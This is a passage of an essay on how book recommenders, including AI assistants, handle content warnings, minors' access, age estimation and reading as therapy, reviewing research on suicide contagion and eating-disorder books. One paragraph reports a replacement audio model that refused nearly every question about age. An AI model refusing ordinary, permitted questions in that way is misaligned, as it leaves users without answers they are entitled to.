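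A warning can also be too detailed. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a brief description on a warning screen raised anxiety no more than a screen without one, while a detailed description raised it further. Earlier work had found that such descriptions reduce how often people view negative images. The two experiments used different materials and measured different things, but together they favour a short, specific description over a bare alert or a long account. Nobody has yet tested this on novels.

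Warnings may also affect how people respond to the work. PsyPost reports a study in which people found paintings less attractive and felt more sadness, anger and anxiety when the paintings came with a content warning.

### Warnings as information for choosing

People still want warnings. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) analysed 198 survey responses from German students. Most students (83%) thought lecturers should give warnings before potentially upsetting material, though 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand and only 31% thought it would soften their reaction to the material. They expected warnings to influence other people more than themselves, as 48% thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material and 71% thought it would lead others to avoid it.

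Sevincer and colleagues reasonably want students to learn about the evidence, since many students expect effects that experiments haven't found. But a person can want a warning without expecting comfort from it. Someone choosing a book for a train journey may want to know that a child dies in it, just as they may want to know that it is 900 pages long. Such a warning succeeds if the reader ends up with a book they are glad to have read, an outcome the meta-analysis did not cover.

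A company should therefore not treat a warning as protection. If a novel is dangerous for a particular reader, a warning probably doesn't reduce the danger, and the reader will probably open the book anyway. Warnings can still help readers choose, and the evidence supports giving them to people who ask, which spares everyone else the spoilers and extra worry.

The StoryGraph, a site where people track and review books, has offered such opt-in warnings since November 2022. Readers list the kinds of content they want to avoid, and the site adjusts their recommendations and puts a warning icon on books that probably contain that content. Details of what each book contains come from reviewers and authors. In the discussion under Nadia Odunayo's feature request, *A user can specify the types of content they want to avoid* (2021), the founder explains that the first version filtered out a book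 after a single report, "in the interests of safety".

One reader in that discussion normally skips warnings for fear of spoilers but always wants to avoid one subject. The feature flagged graphic depictions of that subject in several books they had planned to read, and they called the feature a lifesaver. Another reader complained that *The Secret Garden* carried the icon because one person had reported a "toxic friendship". In a later thread, *Only show content warning symbol if it is verified or percentage*, bethanie_l (2024), who reads a lot of horror, said that nearly all of those books had warnings for sexual assault and that more than half of the warnings were wrong. In December 2025, a user in that thread was thinking of switching the feature off because they had to double-check every flag. In *Traffic Light for Content Warning Triangle*, aliloum (2026) was still asking for colours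 to distinguish graphic content from mild.

Some of this over-flagging happens because each additional reviewer is another chance for a mistaken report. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a particular kind of content. If one report is enough to flag a book, a book with 100 reviewers has a 63% chance of a false flag and a book with 300 has a 95% chance, so popular books are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. If the site instead required reports from 5% of reviewers, the chance for the book with 100 reviewers would fall below 1%, but the site could also miss more real content. If that book did contain the content and each reviewer had only a 3% chance of mentioning it, the stricter rule would miss it about four times in five, while the one-report rule would catch it 95% of the time.

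A horror fan would probably prefer the stricter rule, and someone with a single serious trigger would prefer the looser one. The site could let each of them choose. It could also show how many people reported the content and how severe they thought it was, so readers can judge a doubtful flag themselves.

Authors also have an interest in these labels. In June 2021 the novelist Adiba Jaigirdar found six warnings on her novel *The Henna Wars*, including "child abuse" and "transphobia", for things that do not happen in the book. *Slow-paced, please!* (2021), an issue of Odunayo's newsletter The One-Woman Dev Team Diaries, describes how she changed the site to give precedence to warnings from authors and publishers. This corrects false warnings, but authors also have a reason to leave out true ones, so Odunayo kept the readers' warnings below the authors', with links to the reviews behind them.

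### Why libraries don't set age limits

Under ALA's *Access to Library Resources and Services for Minors*, a twelve-year-old in an American public library should be able to borrow anything an adult can. Libraries may not limit access by age, apparent maturity, education or reading ability, or act in the place of a parent (*in loco parentis*). Parents may guide only their own children's reading. Staff may not comment on whether a book is suitable for someone based on how old they seem.

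This position rests partly on minors' constitutional rights to receive information. People of the same age can also need very different books, and families disagree about what is suitable, so a limit that satisfies one family overrules another. ALA adds that refusing information to a young person can itself do harm. The Canadian Federation of Library Associations (CFLA, 2024) takes a similar position but is more cautious about rights. It says that children have "many of the same" freedoms as adults and that parents may steer their own child's use of the library.

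ALA wants libraries to build collections suited to different stages of development. A children's room helps young readers find picture books without keeping them from the adult shelves. An AI recommender could similarly show children's books first on a child's home page while letting the child search the full catalog.

The ban on comments about suitability is harder to reconcile with readers' advisory, which mostly consists of discussing whether a book suits someone. Al-Kaabi and Saltarski interviewed Swedish public and school librarians after a public argument about *Haunting Adeline*, a dark romance known for its sexual violence. A 14-year-old girl had called it the best book she had ever read. The librarians had no standard procedure for content warnings. They dealt with difficult books mostly by talking with readers, balancing access against protection and trying not to steer them too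 much.

### The case for treating minors differently

Adolescents' judgement develops unevenly. In a 2019 study, the psychologists Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Cognitive capacity, such as memory and reasoning, reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint and resistance to thrills, did not until after 18.

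These findings support age limits in some settings more than others. A 16-year-old can choose a novel from a shelf on a quiet afternoon about as thoughtfully as an adult, but resisting a feed that keeps loading new items late at night takes restraint that develops later. The study therefore supports changing what a feed promotes to teenagers more than it supports stopping them from borrowing a book. It also doesn't show that any particular book harms them.

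Parents can also object that the ALA leaves the decision to them but defends children's right to use the library without anyone watching, so they may have to guide reading they never see. Online, they depend on the company's tools. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about media, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026. Testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for as long as an hour, but the linked parents got no alert (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). A company can't leave protection to parents if its alerts don't reach them. Still, closer supervision would hurt some children, such as one looking for a book about abuse because it is happening at home.

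Schools have duties that public libraries don't, because their staff are responsible for children while parents are absent. ALA's *Access to Resources and Services in the School Library* tells school librarians to choose material that suits pupils' maturity, but counts limits by age or grade among the barriers they should remove. Doing both is hard in a school for 11- to 18-year-olds, because the youngest pupils have access to books chosen for the oldest. A school therefore has a reasonable case for reserving some books for older pupils, though not for the removals in Texas and Salford.

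A commercial recommender can put a book in front of a child who never looked for one, whereas a library usually waits for the child to choose. It does so without a teacher's responsibility. Its operators therefore have good reason to be more careful about what it promotes to minors than about what it lets them find.

### British and European rules

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required some online services to protect children from particular kinds of content. The duties apply to search engines and to services where users post material, if children are likely to use them. Platforms must prevent children from seeing pornography, or anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms that allow such content need "highly effective" age checks. Under codes from Ofcom, the regulator, risky recommender systems should keep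 this material out of children's feeds and rank other harmful content lower, including bullying and serious violence.

A truthful novel about suicide would rarely count as encouraging or promoting it, and the Act is aimed at users' posts, not at books a shop sells. But a cautious filter may not distinguish portraying suicide from encouraging it. Soon after the duties took effect, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit were hiding posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from British users who had not proved their age.

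Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act more generally requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bans showing them advertising based on profiling. Platforms do not have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission recommended strict age verification for pornography and gambling. It also advised platforms to base recommendations more on what children say they want than on what they click, and to let children reset their feeds.

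For book recommendations, the European approach looks better. It changes how a system learns about a child and gives the child some control, without requiring anyone to decide which novels a 15-year-old may see. But "a high level of safety" is hard to check, whereas a regulator can test whether banned material appears in a child's feed. Neither law was written mainly for chatbots, and lawyers have disagreed about how far each applies to an assistant that composes its own answers.

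### Guessing a user's age

AI companies have started to estimate users' ages themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would predict which accounts belonged to people under 18, to protect teenagers while treating "adults like adults". Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that, since August, people who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the system predicts to be under 18, automatically get a separate version of the chatbot.

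Emarat Al Youm's *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026) lists some of the signals ChatGPT uses to estimate a user's age, including the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The system can class someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Since topics count, an adult who mostly asks for young-adult novels could conceivably look younger than they are. OpenAI says a prediction can change, so an account may move to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

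TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. Such complaints can't show how common the error is, but even an accurate system would misclassify many adults on a service used mostly by adults. Suppose 100,000 of a service's one million accounts belong to minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the teen version, so a third of the people there would be adults, while 10,000 minors would keep the adult version.

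Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, asked language models that accept audio to estimate age from recordings of children under 13. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, depending on the model and the test. Every model that answered judged some children aged 5 to 11 to be over 18, and sometimes gave the same recording an age under 13 one time and over 18 another. During the research, one company replaced its model with a new one that refused nearly every question about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that companies' safety claims should be tested on the whole system, because the model inside it can change without notice.

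*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes detecting minors from the text of a conversation alone. A language model first determines whether the conversation calls for an age estimate. If so, it gives a verdict, a confidence score and the remarks that led to the verdict. Checking age only when the stakes are high would spare most people who want a book from the check, and showing the evidence would help people dispute mistakes.

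An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can appeal through Persona, an outside company that may ask for an official ID or a video selfie. If the teen version held back unsparing novels about suicide, the bereaved reader might have to show a passport to get a recommendation. ALA's *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights* sets a different standard for library internet filters, under which users should be able to get a page unblocked with little delay and with respect for their privacy. An identity check may be worth the intrusion for pornography, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants a novel that any adult could take from a library shelf.

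## When reading helps people in distress

Content warnings and age limits are based on the idea that a book can harm a reader's mental health. Many librarians and doctors also believe that the right book can improve it. Bibliotherapy, or reading for that purpose, covers two quite different practices. In self-help bibliotherapy, the reader works through a treatment manual. Most of the manuals that have been tested in trials use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question the thoughts that keep them low and to change what they do day to day. In creative bibliotherapy, people read fiction, poetry or memoir, alone or in a group.

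The evidence for self-help manuals is much better, and people often cite it in support of novels. Popa and Porumbu (2017), in *Bibliotherapy in Clinical Context*, summarised 15 earlier reviews, most of them about self-help, and concluded that every one proved bibliotherapy effective. One of the 15 covers creative bibliotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but Carney and Robertson (2022), in *Five studies evaluating the impact on mental health and mood*, describe that review as finding no therapeutic effect. The bereaved reader asked for a novel, and a trial of a workbook provides almost no evidence about whether a novel would help.

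### Trials of self-help books

The manual tested in the most trials is *Feeling Good*, David Burns's guide to CBT. Six small American trials compared people with depression who got the book at once with people who had to wait for it. *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms* (Morgan and Jorm, 2008) reports a pooled standardised mean difference of −1.36 after four weeks. This is the same measure as the $d$ in the meta-analysis of content warnings, and the minus sign means less depression. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the book was less depressed than about 91% of those still waiting.

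That effect is suspiciously large for a book. It is larger than an earlier review had found for CBT itself compared with usual treatment. One research team ran all six trials, and no group had more than 40 people. The team recruited mostly by advertisement, and the volunteers were motivated and well educated. Someone who knew the book also contacted each participant every week to answer questions and encourage them. A British trial of a different manual recruited patients through their family doctors and found no significant benefit, but it reported on only 62 of its 106 patients.

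Broader reviews mostly give smaller figures. *What makes self-help interventions effective in the management of depressive symptoms?* (Gellatly, Bower and colleagues, 2007) combined 34 trials, most of them of written materials. Cuijpers and colleagues (2011) looked only at programmes that people work through without a therapist or coach, and the National Elf Service summarises their results. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of bibliotherapy for depression and anxiety disorders* (2018) covers children and adolescents. Two reviews from 2025 cover groups that earlier trials had neglected. *The effects of delivery format on the effectiveness and acceptability* (Leung, Wong and colleagues) covers older adults, and *The effectiveness of self-help interventions in the treatment of depressive symptoms* (Vavani, van Luenen and colleagues) covers people in low- and middle-income countries. In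 the table, a higher number means more improvement.

| Who took part | Review | Studies | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of *Feeling Good* | Morgan and Jorm | 6 | 1.36 |
| People with or at risk of depression, any self-help | Gellatly and colleagues | 34 | 0.43 |
| The same, with some guidance | Gellatly and colleagues | 24 comparisons | 0.80 |
| People with depressive symptoms, no guidance | National Elf Service | 7 | 0.28 |
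| Children and adolescents, depression or anxiety | *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of bibliotherapy for depression and anxiety disorders* | 8 | 0.52 |
| Older adults | Leung and colleagues | 7 | 0.46 |
| People in low- and middle-income countries | Vavani and colleagues | 18 | 0.74 |

The unguided trials had 1,362 participants, and their effect of 0.28 means that for about every six people who use such a programme, one benefits who would not have otherwise. The trials with young people had 979 participants, and books helped depressed adolescents more reliably than anxious children. The figure for poorer countries is probably too high, because Vavani and colleagues found signs that journals had not published weaker results, and they included studies with no control group. People with depression often improve somewhat over time, and without a control group that improvement counts as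 an effect of the book.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Gellatly and colleagues examined why effects varied between trials. Effects were larger in trials that used waiting lists as controls, recruited outside clinics, or did not clearly report how they concealed the random allocation. When the analysis considered these features and guidance together, only guidance still made a significant difference.

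The guidance averaged fewer than three sessions, mostly by phone, email or letter, and in 21 of the 24 guided comparisons the helper had no postgraduate qualification in mental health. Helpers who only checked that people were using the materials did not get significantly worse results than those who also offered advice and support. Leung and colleagues, however, found no difference with support for older adults, although seven trials are too few to rule one out.

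Studies of anxious children suggest that guidance can matter a great deal. According to *Assessment and management of anxiety disorders in children and adolescents*, 26% of children recovered in an Australian study that gave their parents only a workbook, compared with 7% of those who got nothing. In another Australian study, parents got a workbook and nine weekly calls or emails, and almost 90% of the children no longer had their main anxiety disorder afterwards. The two studies involved different families, so the calls or emails may not explain the whole gap.

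A book can look more effective than it is when a study compares its readers with people on a waiting list. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it, whereas those in a usual-care group keep seeing a doctor. More than half of the comparisons in Gellatly and colleagues' review used waiting lists.

Small samples add another distortion. Suppose a book's true effect is 0.3, and many teams test it with 20 people in each group. Their results will vary widely by chance, and only those that find an effect of about 0.64 or more will be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly the significant results, even a careful review of the published trials will estimate the effect at more than twice its true size.

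It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Among older adults, the estimate had shrunk to 0.15 after 3 to 12 months, with a confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.74, so the benefit may have vanished or held up well. Cuijpers and colleagues found 0.23 for unguided programmes at 4 to 12 months, almost no decline. *The long-term effects of bibliotherapy in depression treatment*, a 2017 review, concluded that books still help adults in the long term.

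The evidence supports the claim that a good CBT manual helps some people with mild or moderate depression a little if they use it alone, and probably more if somebody checks on them. Some writers make the stronger claim that manuals are equal to therapy. *Bibliotherapy*, an article about recommended reading for psychiatry patients, bases this on five comparisons that found no significant difference between a book and individual therapy. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.48 to 0.28, so either could be noticeably better.

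### Novels, poems and reading groups

Carney and Robertson first asked 148 people to recall a novel they had read, such as *Jane Eyre* or *Frankenstein*, and to rate their state of mind before and after reading it. People remembered feeling better afterwards, but the study had no comparison group, and people may just remember a good novel fondly.

The next two studies had control groups. In one, 139 people read either a randomly assigned short story or a Wikipedia article on a dull subject such as benzene or chairs. The stories did no more for their distress or wellbeing than the articles did. Some of the stories, such as *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny*, were odd choices for adults, so in the other study people could pick from 67 stories. The stories did not improve these 151 participants' mood significantly more than the articles did.

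Carney and Robertson think fiction may help only after a reader has had time to absorb it. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the remembered benefit was never real. The participants were online workers, not people seeking help, and each read one short text, so the null results do not show how a whole novel might affect someone in distress.

Poerio and Totterdell (2020), in *The Effect of Fiction on the Well-Being of Older Adults*, studied something closer to ordinary reading. They randomly assigned 94 people aged 50 to 84 to novels, short stories or non-fiction, and let each person choose one of four audiobooks. Participants listened for four weeks and answered questions for six. Fiction was no better than non-fiction for mood, life satisfaction, loneliness or a sense of meaning. People who were more absorbed in their book and liked it more tended to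 report better wellbeing later, especially more meaning in life. But people whose wellbeing was already improving may have found it easier to get absorbed. Every group got an audiobook, so the trial cannot show whether audiobooks helped at all.

Results for children look better but are hard to summarise. *The effectiveness of creative bibliotherapy* found eight randomised trials, which were too different to combine. Their effect sizes for problems such as anxiety and depression ranged from 0.48 to 1.28. The review calls these effects "small to moderate", though 1.28 is large by the usual convention.

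The most striking claim for difficult books comes from *The effects of trauma and non-trauma literature on relieving PTSD* (Yuan and Li, 2025). Yuan and Li divided 105 Chinese students with mild to moderate PTSD symptoms into three groups for eight weeks. One group read Anne Frank's diary, another read *The Little Prince*, and the third was given no reading. Symptom scores, which started at 31 to 33 on an 80-point scale, fell by 11.2 points with the diary, 5.3 with *The Little Prince* and 1.0 with no reading. If this held up, it would be a good reason not to steer the bereaved reader toward something gentler.

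There are reasons to doubt these results. On a five-point scale of confidence in reading, the two reading groups averaged 3.62 and 3.76 before the trial began, while the third group averaged 2.79. Random allocation would almost never produce a gap that big with 35 people in each group and so little spread within them, yet Yuan and Li describe the groups as comparable. The comparison between the two books is sounder, but the trial used only one book of each kind, so nobody can tell whether the difference came from the trauma in the diary or from the diary being more absorbing. Yuan and Li also excluded students with higher scores and offered psychological support to anyone who reacted strongly, so their results do not show what happens when a badly traumatised person reads such a book alone.

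*A study on the effects of four reading methods*, a controlled comparison of ways to read the Chinese novelist Lao She, also reports that students became less anxious and depressed. Its statistics are hard to trust, because in groups of similar size a larger test statistic should have a smaller $p$-value, but the study reports 7.2 with a $p$ below 0.001 for one group's anxiety and 10.5 with a $p$ of 0.061 for another's.

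In shared reading, a method from the Liverpool charity The Reader, a trained facilitator reads a story or poem aloud to a group of about ten, who talk about it as they go. *Shared reading as an intervention to improve health and well-being in adults* (Järvholm, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies of the method, with 4 to 61 participants each. People with dementia, chronic pain, cancer or mental illness mostly enjoyed the groups and reported feeling better. The only randomised study followed 31 care home residents with dementia. Staff ratings of their quality of life improved and were still higher three months later.

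The depression study shows how fragile such results can be. Symptoms fell significantly over a year, but only 8 of the original 18 people remained. If the 10 who left had been doing badly, the average could have improved without anyone getting better. Järvholm and colleagues also note that people connected with The Reader, or with those who brought the method to Scandinavia, ran many of the studies. No study reported harm, but Järvholm and colleagues want future studies to look for it.

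Part of the disagreement concerns what reading is supposed to improve. *Quantitative methods for group bibliotherapy research* argues against insisting on a sharp distinction between healing an illness and fostering wellbeing. That may suit a public health campaign, but a recommender needs the distinction. A weekly poetry group might make someone less lonely without easing their depression, and a person who came for treatment ought to know that.

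### How a novel might help

The usual explanation of how reading helps goes back to Caroline Shrodes, who wrote about bibliotherapy around 1950. Readers recognise themselves in a character (identification), release emotion with that character (catharsis), and then see their own situation differently (insight). Many writers add the relief of finding that somebody else has been through the same thing. In *Recent developments in bibliotherapy for adolescent depression*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025) give much the same list in clinical terms, as emotional resonance, cognitive restructuring and social support.

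Carney and Robertson object that these ideas are hard to test, and few people have tried. None of the controlled studies of adults above measured catharsis. If identification is what helps readers, a book close to the reader's own trouble should help most. Anne Frank's diary fits that prediction, but shared reading groups deliberately avoid texts about their members' illness, and patients with chronic pain said they were glad the texts were not about pain. A book close to the reader's trouble can also make that trouble worse, as some readers with eating disorders have reported.

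The evidence for insight is mostly recordings of people talking. One team analysed a year of shared reading sessions in a high-security hospital and found that one of four regular members had become more open to other interpretations of events, while another had become more assertive. All four may also have been having therapy or taking medication, which could also explain the changes. Yuan and Li tested whether empathy was how reading helped, but used only measurements from the end of the trial, so empathy may have reduced the students' symptoms, or students with fewer symptoms may have had more attention to spare for other people.

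The effect of company is easier to separate from the effect of the text, because researchers can give people the same company without the book. One study did something like this with 16 people, who attended six sessions of shared reading and six about the built environment. They felt more positive than negative after both, but their sense of purpose in life improved only after the reading. With so few participants, the study would be worth repeating on a larger scale.

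Absorption was the best predictor in Poerio and Totterdell's trial, and readers' advisors already aim for it when they match a book's appeal to a reader. An advisor who wants to help an unhappy person therefore has slightly more reason to look for a book that will absorb them than for one that matches their diagnosis.

### Books on prescription

Neil Frude, a clinical psychologist, started a scheme in Cardiff in 2003 in which doctors prescribed self-help books that patients then borrowed from the public library. The charity The Reading Agency and England's library services have run an English version, Reading Well, since 2013. Health professionals and people with experience of the condition choose the titles together, looking for books that agree with national clinical guidelines and that readers find usable. A doctor can recommend a book from the list, but anyone may borrow one without a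 recommendation. Some lists include memoirs, and those for younger readers include fiction, though the evidence for fiction is much weaker than the evidence for self-help manuals.

Few titles on such lists have been tested in a trial, so a panel mostly has to judge a manual by its method. That judgment is still useful because nobody regulates self-help publishing. *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, an article about anxious young people, cites research finding that the self-help books experts rate worst are more likely to have authors without mental health training, to cover many problems at once and to promise more than research supports. Overpromising should worry anyone building an assistant that learns about books partly from publishers' blurbs, since the book with the boldest promises may look like the best match for someone who asks what will cure their anxiety.

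The schemes have been tested much less thoroughly than *Feeling Good*. Evaluations of Reading Well have relied mainly on loan figures and surveys, in which most borrowers who replied said their book had helped. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many would have improved anyway. Sirisena, Lhussier and colleagues (2024), in *‘The book’s a conversation starter’*, studied a different scheme, Reading for Wellbeing, in which community workers in six areas of north-east England helped people read for pleasure. From interviews, focus groups and observation, they concluded that people joined largely because they already liked reading and wanted to meet others. This finding is useful for designing a scheme, but it also suggests that the scheme may miss isolated people who don't read.

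People who run creative reading schemes are often unsure whether they want to be part of medicine. *Reading as therapy* (2025) reports that practitioners in one part of Britain wanted others to recognise reading as therapeutic but resisted turning it into a medical treatment. Their ambivalence is reasonable, because medical status might bring funding but would also lead people to ask whether novels work as a treatment, and the trial results so far are discouraging.

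### Where the librarian's job ends

Popa and Porumbu use a 1966 definition of bibliotherapy, in which a physician plans and controls the reading as treatment for psychiatric patients, and a trained librarian assists if needed. Much bibliotherapy no longer fits this definition. In most of the trials, people read a manual at home and get an occasional phone call. Some bibliotherapists now work privately, interviewing clients about their troubles and tastes and sending them a list of novels.

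A therapist assesses a person, agrees on a goal, chooses a treatment, checks whether it works and changes the plan if it doesn't. Librarians are not trained to do this and have no standing to ask the questions that therapy requires. Book prescription schemes divide the work sensibly. A panel vets the books, a clinician may assess the patient, and the librarian finds the book and describes it.

Outside such a scheme, the limit depends more on what the librarian claims than on the book's subject. A librarian can tell someone that a workbook is on the national list for depression and that similar books have helped some people in trials, but should not tell them that they have depression or that the workbook could replace their medication. The librarian can tell the bereaved reader that people who have lost someone often call a novel truthful. They should not say that it will help the reader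 grieve, because that is a prognosis, and no trial described here tested such a novel on bereaved readers.

However, most of the helpers in the guided trials that Gellatly and colleagues reviewed were not senior clinicians either. Library advisors routinely do something very similar when they ask a borrower a week later how the book is going. But the helpers in the trials followed a study's plan and worked with participants whom researchers had judged suitable for self-help. A librarian at a public desk has neither safeguard, and needs to know where to send someone who is getting worse.

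A conversational assistant could make that weekly check-in for almost nothing, and it could also choose the book. There seems to be no published trial of therapeutic reading chosen by AI. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes the closest trial, which compared a therapy chatbot with bibliotherapy among 83 university students. Those who used the chatbot improved more in depression and anxiety. To learn whether AI chooses books well, researchers could give people with mild depression the same vetted list, have an assistant choose for some and a librarian for others, let the rest choose for themselves, and measure everyone's symptoms a few months later.

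## When reading harms, and what repetition adds

A trial of books chosen by AI would also need to count the readers who got worse. Studies of reading have seldom looked for them, so the evidence on harm is patchy. Some of it comes from surveys in which readers describe how a book affected them, and some from counts of suicides before and after a story came out. Trials that could show harm directly are rare, because researchers can't ethically give vulnerable people a story they expect to be harmful. For social media, the evidence also includes an inquest into one girl's death and tests of feeds that campaigners ran with invented accounts.

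### Books about eating disorders

In *Literary reading and eating disorders*, Emily Troscianko (2018) surveyed 885 adults with help from the British charity Beat. Nearly all were women, and 773 reported having had an eating disorder. She asked whether books had helped or harmed them, and how fiction about eating disorders affected their mood, self-esteem, feelings about their body, and diet and exercise habits. She also asked how the other fiction they usually read affected them in these ways.

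Each figure in the table appears to be the share of about 400 respondents who reported any help or harm from that type of book.

| Type of book | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-help about eating disorders | 87% | 51% |
| Memoir or biography about eating disorders | 77% | 73% |
| Other non-fiction | 53% | 35% |
| Fiction about eating disorders | 50% | 64% |
| Other fiction | 44% | 32% |

Memoirs ranked second among the types of reading for help and first for harm, but only fiction about eating disorders had a higher figure for harm than for help. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated its effect on their mood at −1.3 on average, compared with +1.1 for the fiction they usually read. Of the 365 people who had read it, 243 said it made their diet and exercise habits worse, 107 noticed no change and 15 noticed an improvement.

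These answers contradict the theory that a novel helps most when its hero shares the reader's trouble. Some respondents compared themselves with the character and felt they weren't ill enough, or picked up new habits from the book. Others took only the parts that suited the illness. A book's subject doesn't fully predict its effect, since one respondent wrote that "Reading the Hobbit, of course, just makes one want food".

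The survey can't show how much of the harm the books caused. Respondents relied on memory, and Troscianko did not ask how ill they were when they read each book. People whose illness was already getting worse may have read more about it. Most respondents came to the survey through eating disorder charities, and people with strong feelings about reading were probably more likely to reply.

*Ethics-testing an eating disorder recovery memoir* (Troscianko, Riestra-Camacho and Carney, 2024) reports a more reassuring result. To decide whether Troscianko should publish a memoir of her own anorexia, the researchers randomly assigned women with restrictive eating disorders to read either the memoir or a book about Zen and consciousness. Among the 64 women whose results they analysed, symptoms improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

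This doesn't refute the survey, because Troscianko tried to avoid harm when writing the memoir and devoted about half of it to recovery, while most such memoirs dwell on the illness. Participants also answered questions about how they felt as they read, which may have helped them whatever the book. Of the 181 people recruited, 116 dropped out, mostly before they started reading. The test was also lenient, since the researchers would have withheld the memoir only if its readers got worse and the gap between the groups was large (over 0.8 standard deviations). The study is still evidence that a book about an eating disorder need not do what the survey respondents described.

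### Readers who want to get worse

Eighteen of the survey's respondents volunteered that they had deliberately looked for books they knew would make their eating disorder worse. One woman in her thirties had done this when she was younger, partly to pick up tips. She now wanted to recover and found such books "just sad".

For these readers, preference satisfaction fails even when the advisor makes no mistakes. The book fits the request, the reader finishes it and comes back for another, and a system trained on requests, clicks or ratings would count each step as a success. The only sign of failure is the reader's considered judgement, which may take years to form. Lawrence's autonomy principle doesn't protect an injurious choice like this, but the standard gives the advisor no other aim.

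The finding doesn't justify suspecting everyone who asks for a novel about anorexia. In the same survey, 69% of respondents with an eating disorder had looked for a book to help themselves, and 31% had looked for one to help someone else with an eating disorder. Any of them could make the request in the same words. The figure of 18 also doesn't measure how common the habit is, because Troscianko hadn't asked about it.

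### Imitation and coping

Researchers call the imitation of portrayed suicides the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel. The modern evidence is strongest for news. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found 8 to 18% more suicides in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. The rise was larger for the method the reports had described, which is hard to explain without imitation.

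The evidence on fiction is much thinner. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) found 12 usable studies that counted suicides or attempts before and after a portrayal, all of them about television or film. Six counted deaths, but only two of these were sound enough for the main estimate, an 18% rise in suicides. Both examined the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. The estimate for attempts was a 33% rise, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to a 109% rise. They also found signs of publication bias. Because the 18% estimate comes from a single television series, it would be a mistake to apply it to novels.

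Even for that series, researchers dispute the figures. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported more suicides than expected among American boys aged 10 to 17 in the months after its release in 2017. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, adjusted their data for a rise in youth suicide that had begun in 2008. The increase among boys in April, the first full month after release, was no larger than the one in March, and the following three months showed no significant increase. Suicides among girls, whom Romer thought more likely to imitate a heroine, rose slightly in April, but the rise could have been due to chance.

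In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that boys might also identify with the heroine's distress. According to Romer's *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), they also argued that advertising before the release could explain the rise in March. Romer found it implausible that a promotion would have as much effect as the show. The 2021 review accounted for the month before release and still found a rise, though two of its authors had led the studies it pooled. The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but national totals can't show whether the people who died had watched it.

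Totals can also hide benefits, because they combine people a story harmed with people it helped. *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of “13 Reasons Why”* (Uhls, Felt and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of teenage viewers who had at some time considered suicide. Some reported more suicidal thoughts after watching, but more than twice as many reported fewer. Romer describes a survey of the second season in which vulnerable viewers who watched to the end were less suicidal than people who hadn't watched, while those who stopped partway did worse. The ending may have helped, or people who were feeling worse may have been more likely to stop.

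Uhls and colleagues ran a trial of the third season, but it can't settle the question. They randomly assigned 157 teenagers to watch or not watch, and a third did the opposite of what they were told. The researchers grouped the teenagers by what they had actually watched, which undid much of the randomisation. They also had to exclude, for ethical reasons, anyone who had seriously considered suicide. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on the series, found both benefits and harms and concluded that the methods were too weak to establish causes.

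Trials can more easily test stories about people who get through a suicidal crisis. These stories may protect people, which researchers call the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues combined six trials with follow-up data on 569 vulnerable people and found that such stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect, over follow-ups of up to four weeks. Written stories also work. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a trial in which 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt read an article online. An article by someone who had been through a crisis slightly lowered readers' suicide risk, and the benefit remained a week later.

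How a story treats suicide therefore seems to matter more than whether it mentions the subject. *Is the narrative the message?* found that suicides fell after news reports about coping, rose after reports with harmful features, and barely changed after reports with neither. A filter that demotes everything about suicide would hide all three kinds. But the bereaved reader wants a novel in which someone dies, and the coping trials left out stories with a death. The nearest evidence comes from news, and it supports more caution about a detailed account of the method, like the one in chapter twelve, than about the subject itself.

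### Molly Russell's feed

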